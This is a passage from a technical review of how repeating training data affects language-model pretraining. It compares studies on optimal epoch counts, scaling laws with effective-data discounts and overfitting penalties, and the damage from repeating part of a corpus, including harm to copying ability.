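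The learning rate and number of epochs were tuned separately for each model. The search started from a reasonable guess, changed one setting at a time by a fixed step, moved to any better run, and stopped when no neighbouring setting improved the loss. Epoch counts were restricted to powers of two. Separate tuning matters when comparing models because a setting that suits a small model can make a large one look worse than it is.

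Adding epochs helped the 300-million-parameter model at first and then hurt it, even though its training loss kept falling. The best number of epochs was 8 for the two smaller models and 4 for the two larger ones. This agrees with the single-run curves, in which larger models reach their lowest loss sooner.

Kim and colleagues' best run for a 150-million-parameter model was only 8 epochs long, which does not fit well with the 59 epochs that Muennighoff and colleagues found best for a 146-million-parameter model with half as much text. Both groups compared finished runs with cosine schedules, so the discrepancy can't come from reading results off a single training curve. The learning rate might explain it. Kim and colleagues tuned it for each model, while Muennighoff and colleagues mostly kept to common settings and expected that a higher rate would make extra epochs lose their value sooner.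 Kim and colleagues also presented the text in the same order in every epoch, and they think reshuffling might have given better results. Nobody has tested which of these accounts for the sevenfold difference.

Increasing the parameter count also helped little. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The training losses were hard to interpret at first because they didn't rise or fall consistently with model size. The two smaller models had trained for 8 epochs and the two larger ones for only 4, so the larger models had had less opportunity to fit the text.

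That is why Kim and colleagues also trained all four model sizes for 4 epochs. In that comparison, training loss fell as size increased, but validation loss eventually rose. If the largest model had failed to train properly, both losses should have been high.

The comparison is complicated by the shape of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has only 16 layers with a width of 2,048, while the 600-million-parameter model has 24 layers with a width of 1,024. The group used its software's default settings and noticed the odd proportions only after most of the experiments had finished. The group does not consider this a serious problem, because the same 1.4-billion-parameter model does better than the smaller ones once weight decay is much stronger.

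The shape could still explain the ranking of the two models, which differed by only about 0.02 nats. In the fits by Yang and colleagues, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.25 nats is proportional to the number of layers raised to the power −0.030. Cutting 24 layers to 16 at the same width would then add about 0.03 nats, which is more than the difference between the two models. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different text and training recipes.

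The 600-million-parameter model was also slightly ahead on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, so its lead is less likely to be due to chance than if it had appeared on only one corpus. The safer conclusion is that, with ordinary weight decay, adding parameters soon stopped helping. It is uncertain whether a 1.4-billion-parameter model with more conventional proportions would have done worse.

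### Does a larger corpus allow more epochs?

All these studies agree that larger models tolerate fewer epochs on a given corpus. They disagree about what happens when the corpus grows.

Kim and colleagues repeated their search on corpora from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, this time tuning weight decay along with the other settings. The best number of epochs rose with the size of the corpus and fell with the size of the model. When both grew in proportion, it stayed around 16. These results suggest that the best number of epochs depends mostly on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens.

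Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend on smaller corpora. The best epoch for their 85-million-parameter model fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew from 10 to 100 million tokens. The disagreement is sharper when the corpus and model grow by the same factor. Yang and colleagues' fitted trends, U^−0.158 for corpus size U and N^−0.314 for model size N, imply that making both ten times larger divides the best epoch by about three, while Kim and colleagues' results imply no change.

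Xue and colleagues trained one model on 134 million tokens and another on 537 million, repeating each corpus the same number of times, well over a hundred. The model with the smaller corpus clearly overfitted, and the other did not. They used a batch size four times as large for the larger corpus to keep the number of updates equal, but they drew the same conclusion from a further comparison at a fixed batch size.

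The other study is by Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, who trained a 331-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on each of five corpora. They also trained it on 200 billion fresh tokens, so that they could work out how much fresh text would have given the same validation loss as a repeated run. They then found the epoch at which the repeated tokens, taken together, were worth only 75% as much as fresh ones:

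epochs at that point ≈ 5.21 + 0.80 log U, with U in billions of tokens.

For a dataset of one billion tokens, the logarithm is zero and the result is about 5.2 epochs. By then the model has processed 5.2 billion tokens and learned about as much as it would have from 3.9 billion fresh ones. If the logarithm is natural, the result rises from about 3.9 epochs for 200 million tokens to 5.8 for 2 billion.

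Yan and colleagues found that a larger corpus allows more repetition before repeated text becomes less effective than fresh text. Validation loss can keep improving for many epochs after that point, so the point could come later as the corpus grows even if the best epoch comes earlier.

| | Kim and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 200M to 1.6B | 10M to 100M | 200M to 2B |
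| What they compared | Separate annealed runs | Checkpoints of one run | Checkpoints of one run |
| Learning rate | Cosine to zero, tuned | Constant | Constant |
| Weight decay | Tuned, often far above 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| What they measured | Epoch count with the lowest final loss | Epoch with the lowest validation loss | Epoch at which repeated tokens are worth 75% of fresh ones |
| Effect of a larger corpus | More epochs | Fewer epochs | More epochs |

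Regularisation is the most obvious difference between the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Stronger weight decay alone raised the best number of epochs for the 300-million-parameter model from 8 to 16 on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay also became weaker as the amount of text increased. The trend Kim and colleagues report therefore describes what happens when a developer adjusts everything together, while Yang and colleagues changed only the amount of text.

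The two studies agree in the one place where their settings are similar. Without embeddings, the 300-million-parameter model has about 103 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is close to the 85 million of Yang and colleagues' model. It did best at 8 epochs on 200 million tokens with ordinary weight decay, while Yang and colleagues' model did best at 9 epochs on 100 million tokens with no weight decay. Extending Yang and colleagues' fits to the larger model and corpus gives an optimum of 7.6 epochs. The agreement may be partly luck, because the grid of epoch counts is coarse, but it suggests that the two groups' basic measurements are compatible.

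The difference in schedule probably also shifts the best epoch. Li and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate earlier made overfitting begin after fewer repetitions. That could change the best epoch at every corpus size without changing whether it rises or falls as the corpus grows, so the schedule alone isn't an adequate explanation.

The two studies' ranges of corpus size do not overlap either, so each trend could be right within its own range. Yang and colleagues' smallest corpus gives 76 updates per epoch, and the extra passes over it may only make up for that small number. An epoch in Kim and colleagues' runs on 200 million tokens has about 800 updates. As the corpus grows, the need for extra passes should disappear, and the benefit of more text could then raise the best epoch again. If so, the fall that Yang and colleagues saw should level off somewhere above 100 million tokens,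 the size of their largest corpus.

Even the figure of 16 epochs at a fixed ratio is approximate. Yang and colleagues' fits predict that it would fall by a factor of 2.7 if the data grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and the model grew in proportion. That is only one or two steps on a grid of powers of two. A fall of that size should have been visible, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

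No one has yet varied the corpus from 10 million to over a billion tokens with the same model, the same weight decay and separate annealed runs, so it isn't known whether a larger corpus calls for more or fewer epochs under ordinary weight decay. A developer who moves from a small pilot corpus to one ten times larger would do better to test a few epoch counts again on the larger corpus.

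## Scaling laws for repeated data

Comparing finished training runs requires hundreds of them and still covers only a few models and corpora. A scaling law that accounted for repetition would let developers estimate a run's loss before training, and might explain why research groups find such different optimal numbers of epochs. Researchers have adapted the Chinchilla law to account for repetition, either by giving repeated tokens less weight than new ones or by adding a penalty for overfitting.

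### Effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues chose the discount. They replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla law with effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as everything the model has read. They assumed that text loses a fixed fraction of its value, 1/R*, each time the model reads it again. The values of successive passes then form a geometric series, which sums to approximately

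D′ = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

The constant R* comes from fitting the law to training runs, and they got about 15.4. Each pass is then worth about 6% less than the one before. For a corpus of one billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of further repetition, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1B | 1B | 100% |
| 4 | 4B | 3.7B | 82% |
| 16 | 16B | 10.6B | 38% |
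| 64 | 64B | 16.1B | 2% |

Four epochs over one billion unique tokens count almost as much as four billion fresh tokens, which fits the very small loss increase in the four-epoch runs. Going from 16 to 64 epochs adds 48 billion training tokens but only 5.5 billion tokens of effective data. Effective data, D′, cannot exceed U(1 + R*), or 16.4 billion tokens here, however long the run.

The same formula discounts parameters beyond the Chinchilla-optimal number for the unique text. The constant for parameters is 5.3, so extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs. For 100 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla optimum is about 7 million parameters. A model with 146 million parameters then counts as having about 43 million.

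### Why the discount cannot produce a rising loss

Effective data grows with every pass, so the data term, B/D′^β, always shrinks, and the predicted loss never rises, though it can flatten. A repeated run is therefore predicted to do at least as well as a single epoch over the same text, but no better than a single epoch over 16.4 times as much fresh text.

Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left harm from extra epochs or parameters out of their formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. They fitted the formula to 182 runs, after excluding most of the runs whose loss rose. The fitted formula greatly underestimates the final loss of their 44-epoch runs.

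Chai and Xiong found that discounting repeated tokens could not explain the loss of many runs. They compared 80 of their repeated runs with models of the same size trained for one epoch on the same number of unique tokens. In 21 cases, the repeated run ended with the higher loss, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. Even if the formula gave repeated tokens no value, it would predict a loss no higher than that of the one-epoch run.

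A single value of R* for all models is also doubtful. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it depend on the model and the corpus:

R* = K·(U/N)^−0.42·N^−0.41.

They fitted this to models of 14 to 600 million parameters, and it fit better than a constant R*. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 19 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. The largest model could therefore get no more from its corpus, however long it trained, than from five times as much fresh text. This law still can't describe overfitting, because it never lets the value of a repeated token fall below zero.

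Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition more directly. They plotted loss against fresh tokens for each model size and read off how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as each run with repeated data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. An R* of 15.4 would put that point at about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, which may explain some of the difference.

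Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens become less valuable as text per parameter increases, and Chai and Xiong find the opposite. Qin and colleagues calculated the number of tokens backwards from a fitted law, which is risky where the loss curve is nearly flat, because an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte greatly changes the result. When Chai and Xiong tried the same method on their own runs, they saw no consistent trend. Their measured curves are therefore better evidence, at least for training without weight decay. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay over values up to 1.6, so each trend could be right for its own training recipe.

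### Adding a penalty for repetition

In May 2026, Lovelace and colleagues proposed a law in which repetition can do harm. They fitted the Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, then used it to predict multi-epoch runs as though every token were fresh. The real losses were higher than predicted, and the excess grew with the number of repetitions. It was larger for bigger models and for smaller corpora. Their simplest law therefore adds one term:

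L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens count as much as new ones in the third term, which falls as training continues. The fourth term rises by the same amount with every repetition. If a model has as many parameters as its corpus has tokens, each repetition adds P nats to the loss.

A two-parameter version of the penalty, P·R·(N/U)^κ, raises the ratio of model parameters to tokens to a power. The four-parameter version, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, also allows the penalty to grow out of proportion to R and allows N and U to have different exponents.

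To fit these laws, Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, including embeddings, on 50 million to 6 billion tokens of FineWeb for up to 16 epochs. Every run had its own cosine schedule. The multi-epoch runs covered a narrower range of 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million tokens. The last column of this table gives R², the share of the variation in loss that each law explains, for the 81 multi-epoch runs with ordinary weight decay.

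| Law | Fitted constants | R², multi-epoch runs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective data | R* = 7.75 | 0.583 |
| One-parameter penalty | P = 0.0231 | 0.950 |
| Two-parameter penalty | P = 0.0219, κ = 1.05 | 0.953 |
| Four-parameter penalty | δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35, γ = 0.64 | 0.995 |

The one-parameter penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The second parameter adds almost nothing, because κ is indistinguishable from 1 given its uncertainty of 0.19. The four-parameter version is clearly better, mainly because the penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions. With δ at 1.68, doubling the repetitions more than triples the penalty.

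The next table applies the fitted constants to a model of 250 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. It leaves out E and A/N^α, which don't change with the number of epochs. All values are in nats.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty, one-parameter | Total | Penalty, four-parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
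| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight epochs give the lowest total of the four in both versions. Going from 8 to 16 epochs lowers the data term by 0.15 nats in both, but raises the penalty by 0.23 nats in the simple version and 0.35 nats in the other.

Chai and Xiong independently found a penalty of nearly the same form. They compared runs on repeated data with runs of the same length on fresh text, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. Repetition increased the loss by about 0.0203·(R·N/U)^1.07 bits per byte, where N includes embeddings. A law with an additive penalty fitted their 175 runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for a law based on effective data.

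The size of the penalty varies much more than its form. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered collection, P changed by only 5%. Strong weight decay cut it by about 70%. When they fitted their law to runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, some as long as 64 epochs, P was only 0.0029, an eighth of its value on their own runs. P seems to depend heavily on the training recipe, so a developer can't safely copy its value from a paper.

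### Training the configurations that the laws recommend

A scaling law can fit old runs closely and still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the unique text and the compute, used each of three laws to calculate the best model size and epoch count, and trained the three resulting models. The effective-data law they tested also discounts parameters.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Four-parameter penalty |
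|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 epochs: 3.23 | 500M, 7 epochs: 3.17 | 700M, 5 epochs: 3.13 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 2.94 | 550M, 6 epochs: 2.93 | 700M, 5 epochs: 2.92 |
| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 3.02 | 950M, 7 epochs: 2.96 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 2.88 |

The model chosen by the penalty law has the lowest loss in every row of the table (losses are converted here from perplexity to nats). Its lead over the effective-data law's choice is only 0.01 nats in the second row, but 0.09 in the third. On 500 million tokens, doubling the compute improved the penalty law's choice but made the other two laws' choices worse. Each configuration in the table was run only once, but the group later retrained the two 700-million-parameter models recommended by the penalty law, and their losses changed by at most about 0.002 nats.

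In a further test on 250 million tokens, following the penalty law led to a model of about 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs, using 10^19 operations. Its loss was 3.14 nats, slightly worse than the 3.13 of a 700-million-parameter model that used half as much compute. The law had predicted that the extra compute would raise the loss, but it overestimated the increase: with the published constants, it gives a loss of 3.22 for the larger model. That model was six times larger than any model trained on repeated text that was used to fit the law.

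### The best number of epochs

The one-parameter law also gives a formula for the best number of epochs. The derivation below is not in the paper by Lovelace and colleagues, who searched for the best configuration numerically. Write M for the number of epochs, 1 + R. With N and U fixed, the part of the loss that varies is

B·U^(−β)·M^(−β) + P·(M − 1)·N/U.

At the minimum, one more pass adds as much to the penalty as it takes off the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

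βB·U^(−β)·M^(−β−1) = PN/U,

and solving for M,

1 + R = [βB·U^(1−β)/(PN)]^(1/(1+β)).

For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the calculated best number of epochs is 8.4. With the fitted β of 0.427, this number is proportional to U^0.40 N^−0.70, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. It therefore rises 2.5-fold with ten times as much text and falls to a fifth with ten times as many parameters.

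The formula also helps explain why models of about 150 million parameters did best with 8 epochs in the runs of Kim and colleagues but with 59 in those of Muennighoff and colleagues. It gives 12 epochs for the first case, using the constants from the FineWeb runs, and 75 for the second, using constants fitted to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. These estimates match the observed values only roughly, and the second isn't an independent test because its constants come from the same set of experiments. Still, a difference in P is enough to produce a gap of this size between the two sets of runs. The formula doesn't explain which part of the recipe made P so different.

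The formula describes less accurately how the best epoch changes across models and corpora. The exponents in this table for the four-parameter law are an approximation for runs of many epochs.

| Source | Kind of minimum | Exponent of N | Exponent of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter law | Final losses | −0.70 | +0.40 |
| Four-parameter law | Final losses | −0.64 | +0.20 |
| Chai and Xiong | Final losses | −0.51 | +0.51 |
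| Yang and colleagues | Lowest point within a run | −0.31 | −0.16 |

Chai and Xiong trained separate models on the same billion tokens, and the best epoch count fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to just under 4 for 2 billion. They summarise the best count as 4.5·(U/N)^0.51, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. Those runs all used the same U, so they don't measure its exponent. In another experiment, they increased the text in proportion to the model, and the best count on web text stayed near 4, which supports a dependence on U/N.

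In all four rows, larger models reach their best epoch sooner, but the effect is much weaker in the runs of Yang and colleagues, and their exponent for U has the opposite sign. The one-parameter law could not have produced their result, because for any β between 0 and 1, its exponent of U is positive and its exponent of N lies between −1 and −0.5. The law's positive exponent for U therefore follows from the form of the equation and is weak evidence that more text allows more epochs.

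The range of corpus sizes used to fit the law probably matters too. For the 85-million-parameter model of Yang and colleagues, which has 162 million parameters with its embeddings, the formula gives 8.6 epochs on 100 million tokens, close to the 9 they measured. On 10 million tokens it gives 3.4, but they measured 14. Lovelace and colleagues did not train on any corpus smaller than 50 million tokens, so their law may not account for the shortage of updates on very small ones.

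The studies also measure different minima, because the laws describe annealed runs and Yang and colleagues used checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate. The two minima would fall at the same epoch if annealing lowered the loss equally at every point in training, but repetition can change how much annealing lowers it.

Chai and Xiong trained a 45-million-parameter model for eight epochs and compared it with a run of equal length on fresh text. The repeated-data run's loss was 0.113 bits per byte higher just before the final learning-rate decay and 0.169 higher by the end. The decay therefore made repetition more harmful, which would tend to favour fewer epochs in finished runs. If this effect is stronger for larger models or smaller corpora, it would also change the exponents. Nobody has measured both minima over the same range of models and corpora.

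### Spending compute on parameters or epochs

For a developer with extra compute and a fixed corpus, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing both parameters and epochs, but epochs slightly faster, because in their fitted scaling law extra parameters lose value sooner than extra epochs do. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend making the model larger and reducing the number of epochs once compute exceeds some amount.

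Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in the earlier study. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own. Both groups used C4, but their tokenisers, preprocessing and training code differed. A Chinchilla law should fit runs without repeated data well, but the borrowed constants gave an R² of only 0.711 on the 29 single-epoch runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Refitting the constants raised the R² to 0.989.

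The discount on parameters had been making up for the error. Adding both discounts raised the R² for all runs by 0.346 with the borrowed constants, but by only 0.070 with the refitted ones. The constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which practically removes the discount. The advice for 25 billion tokens then reversed, and the recommended models were larger than under the original fit.

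The reanalysis undermines the argument from the fitted law, but not the direct comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues on 25 billion tokens, in which the smaller model's loss was 0.017 nats lower. The one-parameter penalty law, with the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, also predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, by 0.004 nats. The penalty is only about 0.006 nats for either model, because the corpus is large compared with both. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the later advice, which applies when overfitting is a substantial part of the loss.

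Chai and Xiong's fit gives a third answer, in which the best model size and the best number of epochs both grow roughly as the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving at five or six epochs. On 500 million tokens, the lowest predicted loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Up to that point, ignoring the harm from repetition makes little difference. It leads to a model up to a fifth smaller, but raises the loss by no more than 0.002 bits per byte.

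Chai and Xiong's fit covers only runs with at least five training tokens per parameter, and they accept that larger models and fewer epochs may be better below that range. The best model that Lovelace and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens with ordinary weight decay and 2 × 10^19 operations had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three epochs, or 0.7 tokens per parameter. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from studying different budgets. Increasing parameters and epochs together works well when compute is modest relative to the amount of text. Larger models trained for fewer epochs have done better in tests where compute was very large relative to the text, but those tests used only a few hundred million unique tokens.

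If compute is effectively unlimited, a law can leave out the number of epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) aims to predict the best achievable loss from model size and unique text alone. Yang and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to the lowest points of 35 training settings:

minimum loss = 1.25 + a/N^0.19 + b/U^0.19,

where a and b are constants. It fits with an R² of 0.996. A law like this can help a developer decide whether collecting more text is worthwhile, but it can't give the length of a run.

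### A U-shaped law for diffusion models

Effective data could also describe overfitting if the formula allowed it to shrink. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, proposed such a law for models that learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. They fitted it to more than 20,000 runs. In the notation used here,

D′ = U·(1 + R)^1.49·exp[−(R/s)^0.40], with s = 254·U^0.39/N^0.55.

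Effective data D′ grows at first because of the power of 1 + R, then shrinks because of the exponential. Since the data term is B/D′^β, the loss falls and then rises. Setting the derivative of D′ to zero puts the turning point at about 27s, so the best epoch count grows as U^0.39 and falls as N^0.55. These exponents have the same signs as those in the penalty laws, though these models tolerate far more repetition.

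D′ is hard to interpret as an amount of fresh text here. For a model of 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the formula makes two epochs worth 2.2 trillion fresh tokens, more than the 2 trillion the model has read. The equation is better seen as a flexible curve that happens to have the right shape. Ni and colleagues say they have no strict theoretical justification for it.

For the same model and corpus, they predict that validation loss will start to rise after about 1,100 epochs. Such a run would process over a quadrillion tokens, and nobody has tried it. Even within the range of their experiments, the best combination predicted by the fitted law tends to have too many epochs and too few parameters.

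### Beyond the fitted range

None of these laws can describe double descent. Ni and colleagues saw it in a few long runs and cut off the second part of those curves before fitting. Lovelace and colleagues list this as a limitation of their law, whose penalty keeps growing as training continues.

The laws also use only the numbers of parameters, tokens and epochs, so a law fitted to ordinary epochs would predict the same loss for any ordering of the text. Chai and Xiong changed the order while keeping all three numbers the same. The model's loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when it read each part of the corpus several times in a row instead of once per epoch.

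Chai and Xiong also showed that extrapolation can fail badly. They combined effective data with an additive penalty and fitted the resulting law to 73 runs, with an R² of 0.98. They then applied it to corpora 5 to 20 times smaller than those in the fit. The law predicted that 12 epochs would beat one, but 12 epochs did worse in all four cases they tested.

Applying the penalty laws to frontier models would mean extrapolating far beyond the experiments used to fit them. In their main fits, Lovelace and colleagues trained models of up to 500 million parameters on repeated text, and Chai and Xiong trained models of up to 361 million. The follow-up tests by Lovelace and colleagues reached 5 billion parameters, but used at most 500 million unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on far more text, but their law cannot represent a rising loss. A developer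 planning a large run can estimate P from a few smaller runs with the same recipe, then use a penalty law to choose which epoch counts to test.

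## When only part of the corpus is repeated

The penalty laws describe runs that repeat the whole corpus equally often. But most large runs train on most of their text once and repeat a small part many times, either because developers value that part or because their filters missed copies of the same page. Overfitting on a small part is harder to notice, and it can raise the loss on all other text.

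### Why the training curve looks healthy

Most of each batch in such a run is new to the model, so the average training loss stays close to the loss on unseen text even when the model has memorised the repeated part. Suppose a fraction f of the training tokens comes from repeated text, and the rest is fresh text of the same kind as the validation set. Then

average training loss = (1 − f)·(validation loss) + f·(loss on repeated text),

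gap = f·(validation loss − loss on repeated text).

If the model has completely memorised the repeated text, its loss on that text is zero, and the gap between training and validation loss is f times the validation loss, where f is the fraction of training tokens that are repeated. With a validation loss of 2.2 nats, the gap is 0.22 nats when a tenth of the tokens are repeated, but only 0.02 nats when a hundredth are. A gap that small is easy to mistake for noise.

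*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses rough numbers to show why training might lead to this outcome. A model of 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats, and one of 400 million about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises a repeated tenth of its training text, reducing its loss there to zero, and as a result predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0. Because training minimises that average, it can lead to memorisation even though the loss on new text is 0.2 nats higher, and a developer who watched only the average would see a small improvement.

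### A middling number of repeats does the most harm

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from repeating a small subset many times. They held the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset, for example repeating 1% of the data 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. The test text contained none of the repeated documents.

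Repeating a mid-sized subset a moderate number of times did the most harm. A few repeats of a large subset did little harm, as did a great many repeats of a tiny one. An 800-million-parameter model did worst with about 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data, which raised its loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. The suggested explanation is that the model can memorise a mid-sized subset, but only by using much of its capacity, whereas a large subset seen a few times is too much to memorise and a tiny one takes up little capacity.

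The harmful range of repeat counts shifts lower as models grow. For a model with 800 million parameters, the fitted range in which repetition does at least half its maximum damage is roughly 40 to 1,800 repeats. Both ends of that range fall approximately in inverse proportion to the square root of the parameter count. With 122 repeats, models below 100 million parameters were almost unaffected, while larger ones did worse than the usual scaling trend. A pilot run with a small model can therefore miss a problem that appears in the full-size model.

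Repeating part of the corpus can harm a model without making its validation loss rise. When 90% of the tokens were repeated, the test loss of some models with 800 million parameters fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. At 50%, the rise became a long plateau. At 10% or less, the loss would probably just fall more slowly than it should, and a developer would need to compare it with a run without repeats to recognise the harm. If the developer tracks the loss on the repeated subset separately, a value approaching zero is another warning sign, because the damage peaked there.

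### Damage to copying

Repetition harmed copying more than general prediction. To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel pasted 11 times in a row. A model that copies well can use the earlier copies to predict the later ones. When 3% of training tokens were repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied no better than models a third their size trained without repeated data. Their general test loss rose no more than if they had been 15% smaller.

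Transformers copy text partly through induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads bring information forward from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". On a test of how well heads find these earlier matches in random text, the same 3% of repeated tokens lowered performance, on average, as much as a 32% reduction in the model's parameters would.

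The effect is visible in single predictions. For the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending a probability above 97% after "Pot". The model trained with 10% repeated tokens gave it less than 4%. One-layer models use a simpler form of copying than induction heads, so repetition can harm more than one copying mechanism. In a two-layer model, the researchers couldn't tell whether the induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it, so the experiments don't establish that memorised text displaces induction heads.

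### Runs of Chinchilla length

Those models all trained on 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, instead made training length proportional to model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web text. The standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained most of the models for other lengths, from a quarter to four times the standard. Repeated documents again made up 10% of the tokens.

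The final loss was again highest at an intermediate number of repeats. At the peak, it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a matching run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The 34-million-parameter model did worst when a set of about 50,000 tokens appeared about 1,400 times in its training data, and the 344-million-parameter model did worst when a set of 4.5 million tokens appeared about 155 times. The peak locations are approximate because each combination of settings had only one run and many of the peaks were broad.

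The fitted repeat count at the peak falls as N^−0.96, much faster than the square-root trend in the earlier study. Much of the difference may come from how the two groups count parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues include embeddings, which make up most of their smallest model. Without embeddings, their smallest and largest models have 4.9 and 169 million parameters. The repeat count at the peak falls from 1,400 to 155 over that range, which gives an exponent of about −0.62. The earlier study almost certainly leaves embeddings out, because it reports models as small as 1.5 million parameters with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

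Training for longer hardly changed the repeat count at which the damage peaked, which fits poorly with the capacity explanation. Because the repeated share of the training data is fixed, a run four times as long has a repeated subset four times as large at the same repeat count. If the peak depended only on how much text the model could hold, the longer run should have peaked at the same subset size, and therefore at a higher repeat count. The number of times a model sees each document seems to matter in its own right.

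### Compute-equivalent loss

A loss 3% above the baseline sounds minor. To judge its cost, Chudnovsky and colleagues asked how much compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. If that is C* and the repeated run used C, the compute-equivalent loss is

1 − C*/C.

They found C* from a curve fitted to their six standard runs without repeats:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 · C^−0.317.

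The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. At that compute, the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats, which is 0.56 above the floor of 2.365. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 0.08 nats higher. That is less than 3% of the total loss but about 14% of the part above the floor, the only part that more compute can reduce. This part shrinks slowly with compute C, as C^−0.317, so reducing it by a factor of 1.14 takes 1.14^(1/0.317), or about 1.5, times as much compute. The repeated run therefore did only as well as a run on fresh data with 67% as much compute, equivalent to losing 33% of its compute.

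The repeated documents used roughly 10% of the training compute, so the run would have wasted only about that much if they had taught the model nothing and done no other harm. The rest of the wasted compute comes from poorer use of the other 90%. Across the six model sizes, the worst compute-equivalent loss rises from 19% for the two smallest models to 33% for the largest.

Chudnovsky and colleagues treat these percentages as point estimates, because six data points are barely enough to fit a curve with three constants. They are more confident that a peak exists. The curve misses its six points by up to 0.015 nats, and an error of that size in the baseline for the largest model would put its compute-equivalent loss anywhere from about 27% to 38%. The largest model's percentage is also the most sensitive to where the floor lies, because the fitted curve places smaller models farther from the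 floor, with the 34-million-parameter model about 2.4 nats above it. The paper instead describes the smaller models as closer to the floor and so more uncertain.

### Small domains in a larger mixture

Developers also repeat text on purpose. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, mixed a small specialised corpus into the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model, then trained the model further on that corpus alone, a stage called fine-tuning. They did this separately for music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each. The mixture lowered the final loss on unseen text from the domain by 0.8% to 2.0%, compared with saving the specialised text for fine-tuning.

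The number of passes over a domain is the length of the run in tokens times the domain's share of the training mix, divided by the domain's size in tokens. In a run of 200 billion tokens, giving a 300-million-token music dataset a 5% share means about 33 passes. That share was still among the best for music at the end of the run. A 10% share gave the lowest loss on unseen music at first, but the loss began to rise after 50 to 70 billion tokens, or 17 to 23 passes. When the model was fine-tuned on music alone, the loss began to rise after roughly five passes.

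Baek and colleagues conclude that the surrounding general text acts as a regulariser. The comparison with fine-tuning is confounded, because fine-tuning also starts from a trained model and uses a different learning rate and almost no weight decay. The comparison between the 5% and 10% shares is better evidence, since those runs used the same recipe.

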